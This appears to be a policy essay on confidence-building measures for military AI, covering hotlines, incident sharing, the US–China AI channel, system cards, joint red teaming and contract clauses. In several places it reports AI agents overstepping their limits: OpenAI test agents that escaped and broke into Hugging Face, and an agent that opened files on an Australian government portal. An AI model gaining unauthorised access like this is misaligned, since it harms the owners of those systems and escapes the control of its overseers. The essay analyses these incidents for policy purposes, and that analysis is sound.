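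Analysts could judge a government's intentions if they could see how it uses general-purpose models. Some software has a clear purpose. Hickey mentions Donovan and AIP, two systems built around such models that companies were testing for battlefield assessment and planning. The purpose of a general chat tool on a classified network is harder to identify, and only the government has the records of what its staff type. It could prove its peaceful intentions by opening those records, but its rival would then also see the intelligence reports that staff had pasted in. Vaynman and Volpe describe this inspection problem.

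The fourth factor, deployment, concerns who gets a model, on what terms and how quickly they could convert it to military use. Slow conversion gives outsiders time to notice. In Hickey's framework, conversion includes research for specific military applications, fitting a model to military hardware and testing it. A missile-guidance system might need all of this, but an officer who already has the model on a classified network only has to ask it a different question, as the planners with the logistics tool did.

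Hickey also expects a developer's policies and choice of partners to help outsiders judge its intentions. A published rule against use in weapons would be at least one clue, but US policy has since made it less useful. According to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

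Hickey's ratings are reasoned judgements, and he did not test whether real analysts could tell the two kinds of use apart. He acknowledges that the technology is too new for anyone to know how distinguishable it will be. He adds that the same models might help analysts recognise military activity by sorting through large amounts of public information. They can also produce convincing false information, and he leaves open which effect will be larger.

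Analysts rarely judge intent from one technology. A government preparing an invasion has to move troops, fuel and field hospitals, and its neighbours can watch for those whatever software its planners use. The ambiguity of the model matters more when the hostile act happens entirely on computers, as in espionage or cyberattacks. There are then no troop movements to watch, and an accident at a developer could look much the same from outside as a state operation.

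### Does agreement depend on a narrow scope?

Diplomats have a good reason for limiting these measures to armed forces. A defence minister can promise how soldiers will test and use a system, because soldiers follow orders, but can't make the same promise for a private firm without legislation, and perhaps not for a foreign firm at all. A measure that covered developers would also involve trade secrets and industrial policy, which defence ministries do not control. On this view, a wider Declaration would have had few endorsers, so it was better to get modest promises from 58 governments.

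Civilian negotiators can make the equivalent argument for leaving the military out. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments' top priority was help for countries with less AI capacity, according to Tanner and colleagues. A dispute over weapons could easily have displaced that priority. The Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus after negotiators excluded military use, which is consistent with the argument, but they also made other important changes. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the previous draft called for governments to negotiate a declaration, while the final text requires only consultations on "common understandings".

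The UN votes suggest that who sponsors a text and what it demands matter at least as much as its scope. The Russian draft of November 2026 also excluded military use, yet more governments opposed it or abstained than voted for it. EconoTimes reported no objections about military AI. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, the EU complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process, and Canada objected mainly to the procedure.

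Of the two 2025 resolutions on military AI, the one on nuclear command systems had the narrower subject but drew more abstentions in the First Committee. Klare reports that 44 states abstained on it, compared with 5 on the general resolution, which was broader but less demanding.

A narrow scope can also suit governments that want to avoid restrictions. Russia sponsored a draft resolution on civilian AI that left out military AI, and its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on it, according to 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию* (2026). A government with that view can support leaving military AI out of a civilian forum and then oppose new rules in the military forum.

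The argument for a narrow scope is strongest against measures that would limit what developers build or open their training records to foreign officials. Few governments would accept such measures, and the leading AI powers would probably refuse. The argument is weaker against a promise to share information after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another government would have needed to know only that a test had escaped, which company was running it and whether it had stopped. OpenAI could have shared this without revealing its model weights or military contracts. Incident sharing was among the main subjects of the AI talks at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, where leaders also held a working lunch with technology executives.

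## Which measures could reach the developers?

The firm that trained a model usually knows the most about it, so a confidence-building measure that leaves the firm out gives other states incomplete information. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to involve developers, or to cover a model before any armed force adopts it. In judging these proposals, it helps to ask whether the developer takes part, whether the measure applies before adoption, whether another state can check it, and whether anyone practises it today.

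The fullest list of measures comes from a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held in 2023. Shoker and colleagues, who wrote up the workshop, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They knew better than most diplomats what a developer could disclose, but their employers also stood to gain if governments settled for voluntary measures that were easy to meet. They left out cyber risks because they thought the subject deserved its own forum. This kept the workshop manageable but excluded the kind of risk seen in both of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, in which agents got into other people's computers.

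### Hotlines and incident reports

Two governments can use a crisis hotline to ask about an event and explain it. Shoker and colleagues think AI gives officials a new reason to call: to find out who or what caused the event. For example, a ship may have turned towards a tanker because its captain decided to, or because a tired officer accepted a program's recommendation. Officials can also use the hotline to explain in advance which acts they would treat as crossing a red line.

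A hotline is of little use if the other side doesn't answer. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the military saw such contacts as a disadvantage. Another thought Chinese officers mainly wanted to avoid blame for a mistake. Shoker and colleagues add that with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis talks between the other two.

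*China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the US and Chinese armed forces' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. The article mentions no AI developers at either meeting.

Incident sharing depends more on the developer. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and healthcare, where organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. The workshop's participants wanted a similar database for incidents that affect international security, perhaps focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour.

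They did not settle what would count as an incident. Discovering that a model can design a toxin is different from discovering that somebody has used an ordinary model to mass-produce spam. It was also unclear why a firm would report its own failures, or how anyone could confirm a report while respecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries use anonymous reports, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties. Shoker and colleagues compare the body that might run such a scheme to the emergency response teams that many countries have for cyberattacks. They note that this body would need money and enough staff to check the reports.

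Some developers now publish reports on their own serious incidents, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to EU officials. Governments outside the EU have no right to see those reports, and a firm that publishes its own reports voluntarily can decide what to leave out. But the victim of an intrusion can check the firm's account against its own records, which is more verification than most confidence-building measures for AI allow.

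### The US–China channel

The closest thing to incident sharing between rival governments is the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Earlier that month, they held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, names Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders of the two teams. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on the channel and on further dialogue at the White House.

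*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts both governments published. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Neither limits the channel to military systems, so it could cover a test that escapes from a laboratory. The crisis-communication item in paragraph 23 of REAIM's Pathways does not cover such a case. But the developers have no public role in the channel. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue "inter-governmental", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

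A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows the incident happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

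If the agent that opened files on an Australian government portal in June had opened them on a Chinese one, Washington would have owed Beijing a warning under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, although Chinese investigators would have been just as suspicious. Even Triolo's lower threshold would not have produced a quick warning about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible. By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

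The next exchange was due by November, and it is unclear whether it took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The presidents met on 19 November. Two days later, United Daily News reported that the next round was still to come, on 27 November. No other outlet appears to have confirmed that date, and in early December no public record of a meeting that day was readily available. The presidents' conversation might count as the promised exchange, but officials would have needed a working session to discuss test methods.

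The known result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns how armed forces use AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would apply equally to commercial models and purpose-built software, but it places no obligation on the firms that make them.

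In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the US and Chinese governments extend their AI talks to what developers must do before they release a system. Measures for armed forces have the least effect at that stage.

### System cards and content labels

A developer can publish a system card that summarises a model's intended uses, tests and limits. Readers do not need access to the model, and the card need not reveal enough for others to copy it. For models in defence use, Shoker and colleagues would also have the card cover the risk that people rely on the model too much, which could help outsiders understand an accident. They cite a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon deployed in a conflict. Experts could not agree on how much the drone had done by itself.

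Outsiders can't easily verify a system card. Rival states may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what a model can do. Shoker and colleagues also point out that many cards describe the base model, before the developer's final round of training, while the public can use only the finished product, so an outside tester can't repeat the developer's tests. They recommend combining the cards with joint testing and putting them where policymakers will see them, in language policymakers can follow.

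The leading US developers now routinely publish system cards with new models. But foreign analysts can learn little from a public model's card about a version adapted for defence customers, such as Claude Gov. Developers could easily improve the cards by adding one line stating whether they supply such a version and whether the card's results apply to it.

Content provenance is a record of where a picture, recording or text came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops technical standards for these records. A record can show which model and version produced an image and how people later edited it. A watermark is a pattern that the developer's system hides in the output itself. Foreign officials could look for either when a video shows a president telling his soldiers to surrender, as a faked video of Volodymyr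 Zelenskyy did in March 2022.

Shoker and colleagues admit that people can remove these marks. Rewording a text can destroy its watermark, and ordinary JPEG compression removes some watermarks from images. A forger can also add a watermark to genuine footage to make it look fake. Small developers may not be able to afford the technology, larger ones may fear annoying their customers, and some governments like tools that nobody can trace back to them. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a state could still promise to label the AI-generated material in its diplomatic and security work, even if no other state does.

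Several large developers already label the images their models produce, though many others do not. Labels help with forged speeches and faked battlefield pictures. They help much less with models licensed to defence ministries, because foreign officials never see most of the output.

### Testing together

In joint red teaming, developers and outsiders probe a model together and exchange what they find. Shoker and colleagues say this often means discovering what the model can do and takes little background in machine learning, so diplomats could take part. One precedent they had in mind was the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other firms were opening their models to public testers. The other was Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre hosts. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in 2022.

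Table-top exercises reveal even less about the models, because nobody has to run a model. If governments are not ready to meet, academics and former officials can start with informal talks, known as track 2 diplomacy. Shoker and colleagues suggested NATO's centre and UNIDIR as hosts, but acknowledged that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

The United States and China are roughly at that stage. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution run a track 2 dialogue on AI and international security, and UNIDIR discussed the dialogue's value as a confidence-building measure with Tsinghua's researchers in February 2026. There is no readily available record of a developer letting officials from a rival state join its red team.

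Developers can also exchange datasets and evaluations. Shoker and colleagues describe datasets of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and tests of whether it refuses them. Small firms that can't hire many outside experts would benefit most. US arms-export rules restrict what a firm may tell foreigners about some dual-use technologies, so many developers test only with information that the rules do not cover. Refusals also protect only against dangers that somebody has already identified. Shoker and colleagues doubt that access to data would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty.

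Shared evaluations are unusually easy to check, because developers have published many of their safety tests and any government can run a published test on a model that it can buy or download. However, most existing tests were not written for defence ministries. A foreign ministry would learn more from a shared set of crisis scenarios, each with and without a deadline, given how much deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's war games. Whoever writes the scenarios would have to keep some private so that developers could not train on them.

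### Tests before release

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer gives the evaluators early access, and the evaluators share their findings with the developer and sometimes publish a summary. Private evaluators do similar work. The developer can still change the model before release, but hardly ever can once a defence ministry is negotiating a licence.

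Other states have trouble checking the results. A rival government may not believe the summary, and developers are unlikely to give its experts early access. The two governments could instead exchange test methods, as Bessent said he expected, and each could apply them to its own country's models. They would still have to trust each other's reported results, unless they both accepted an evaluator from a third country.

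Foreign evaluators can check more after a model is released. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so evaluators can test the models without permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than US models. The Chinese government had little reason to find the evaluation reassuring, since the center belongs to the US Commerce Department. But Chinese researchers had the same models and could repeat any test that the center had described in enough detail.

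A general test before release can give the ministry, and perhaps neighbouring states, an early idea of where to look for problems, but it can't replace the ministry's own test for a defined use.

### Contract clauses and voluntary guidelines

A government that has made a promise about military AI can write the duties needed to keep it into its contracts with developers. If the model is inside another company's product, a "flow-down" clause can require that company to pass those duties on to the developer. These clauses would require the developer to help the government keep its promise, unlike terms of use, which restrict the customer.

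Four contract clauses would cover much of what a ministry needs for the Political Declaration. The developer would give notice before replacing a model, so that the ministry could test the new version first. It would let the ministry's own auditors read its training records at the developer's premises. It would report serious faults that it or its other customers had found. It would also allow the ministry to publish the model's version and the dates of its tests. Without this last clause, a ministry may promise other states information that its supplier considers confidential.

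The closest example in current policy is a rule in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum that bars companies from modifying systems without the government's approval. The rule protects the government as buyer and benefits foreign governments only indirectly. They would learn more if the Pentagon put such duties into its standard contract clauses, since it publishes its procurement regulations. Foreign officials could then read what every supplier had to do, but they could not tell whether a particular supplier had complied.

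A standard clause could also influence a developer's next model, because a developer that expects an audit will keep better records. A small ministry may have to buy jointly with others to get such a clause. Clauses don't help when a ministry downloads a model's weights, because it has no contract in which the developer accepts extra duties.

UNIDIR is trying to reach developers without relying on a contract. Its Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, launched at the A Coruña summit, sets out voluntary guidelines for companies. UNIDIR also presents it as a guide for governments, which could use it when they buy AI. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation collaborated on the framework, but UNIDIR said this did not imply endorsement or a binding commitment.

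The framework was still under development in October. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said then that companies' decisions on design "determine whether AI-enabled military capabilities are ultimately reliable", the Associated Press reported. UNIDIR planned to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors. It also planned to open a forum on military AI that month. The forum could give developers and officials from rival countries a regular place to meet, which the Declaration's endorsers do not offer them. But a foreign government cannot yet learn anything about a particular model from a guideline that no firm has signed. UNIDIR could make the guideline more useful by asking firms to state publicly which parts they follow and why they reject the others.

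### Objections from firms and governments

Developers often regard their training data and methods as trade secrets, which they could keep under most of these measures. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate from research into making models more capable, and that commercial developers are often willing to publish the safety work. The two overlap more than they suggest, because a test that gets a model to do something dangerous also shows competitors what is possible. An audit of training records would require access to secret material, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the records and report only a conclusion.

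Governments worry more about helping a rival, who could exploit a known weakness or use better test methods to build better weapons. Within ten days in November, Bessent looked forward to exchanging test practices with China and said that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two positions are compatible if the governments share what prevents accidents and withhold what improves performance. A warning that a test has escaped, with the internet addresses it is using, contains little that the victim could not eventually find in its own logs. A method for making a targeting model more accurate would help a rival far more, and a government can reasonably refuse to share it.

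A developer that takes part may also appear to speak for its government. If a US firm assured a foreign ministry that the Pentagon does not use its model to choose targets, the ministry might take this for official policy. But the firm might be guessing, because it may not be able to see the Pentagon's prompts. It would also be risking its business, since the Pentagon counted an executive's questions about a military use of Claude against Anthropic. Firms should report only what they know first-hand, such as how they tested a version of a model or whether one of their agents has escaped, and leave statements about soldiers to the government that commands them.

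Shoker and colleagues point out that officials may struggle to reassure foreign counterparts if they don't know what the models developed in their own country can do. But a government can use any of these measures without vouching for everything a firm does. For an incident channel, it needs a law or contract that requires the firm to report incidents quickly. For voluntary measures, it can name the firms that have agreed to take part and make no claim about the rest.

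### Publishing a licensed model's approved uses

A government could promise to tell other states which uses its armed forces have approved for the models they license. Shoker and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which states share their procedures instead of details about their systems. A government could publish its minimum standards, or only say which capabilities need extra approval and which officials give it.

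It is hard to choose how much detail to publish. "Intelligence support" could mean almost anything, while "summaries of radio messages intercepted near the northern border" would reveal an operation. A description between the two would work, such as "summaries of intelligence reports, which an analyst compares with the originals before anyone acts on them". The public entry for a model might list that use and logistics summaries as approved, state that recommending targets is not approved, name the deputy minister who decides and give the month of the last test. It would leave out the units, the number of users, the prompts and the error rates.

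To keep its promise, the ministry must know how its staff use the model. Its engineers could build a separate tool for each approved use and have each tool label every request in the logs. An internal inspector would read a sample of the logs each month. If planners had started asking the logistics tool which enemy depots to attack, the inspector would probably notice eventually. The ministry would then have to stop them, or test and approve the new use and change the entry. It could report that it had found and ended an unapproved use without naming the headquarters involved.

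The developer would only have to agree in the contract that the ministry may publish the entry, and give notice before changing the model so that the test date stayed meaningful. It would not need to see any prompts or confirm what soldiers do. The government would make the promise for every licensed model, so changing suppliers would not end it.

Other states could compare the entries with public tenders, budgets and court papers, and ask about any differences at a yearly meeting. The ministry could let them check somewhat more with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Each month the ministry would write a detailed, secret list of approved uses, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish only the fingerprint. After a crisis, it could show a neighbour the old list and the random number in confidence. The neighbour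 could then recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the ministry had altered the list since publishing the fingerprint, though this would not prove that the soldiers had followed it.

The promise would be hardest to keep in wartime. A ministry that decided to use a model for targeting would have to announce the change, break its promise or suspend the public entries. Few governments would announce such a change just before an attack, so the promise should let them suspend the entries if they declare the suspension. The neighbours would not learn what had changed, but they would know that the old entries no longer applied, and they could ask why.

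### How the proposals compare

The table counts red teaming and table-top exercises as one measure, and UNIDIR's framework and forum as another. "Before adoption" means the measure can cover a model that no armed force has started using.

| Measure | Does the developer take part? | Does it apply before adoption? | Can another state check it? | Does anyone practise it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
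| Crisis hotlines | Not directly | Only if they cover developers' tests | It can check that someone answers | Yes, between governments and armed forces |
| Incident sharing | Yes | Yes | Partly, if it was the victim | Partly, through firms' own reports and EU rules |
| System cards | Yes | Yes | Partly, for the public version | Yes |
| Content provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the label survives | Yes, but unevenly |
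| Joint red teaming and exercises | Yes in red teaming, optional in exercises | Yes | Yes, if it takes part | Rarely between rivals |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes, for published tests and available models | Partly |
| Procurement clauses | Yes | Mostly no, though they can influence later models | It can read published clauses, not check compliance | Partly, to protect the buyer |
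| UNIDIR's framework and forum | Yes, voluntarily | Yes | Not yet | Framework still in development in October 2026 |
| US–China channel and dialogue | No public role | Yes, in principle | Partly, by comparing a warning with its own records | First dialogue held, no public record of an alert |
| Government or outside tests before release | Yes | Yes | Rarely before release, more easily afterwards | Yes, for some frontier models |
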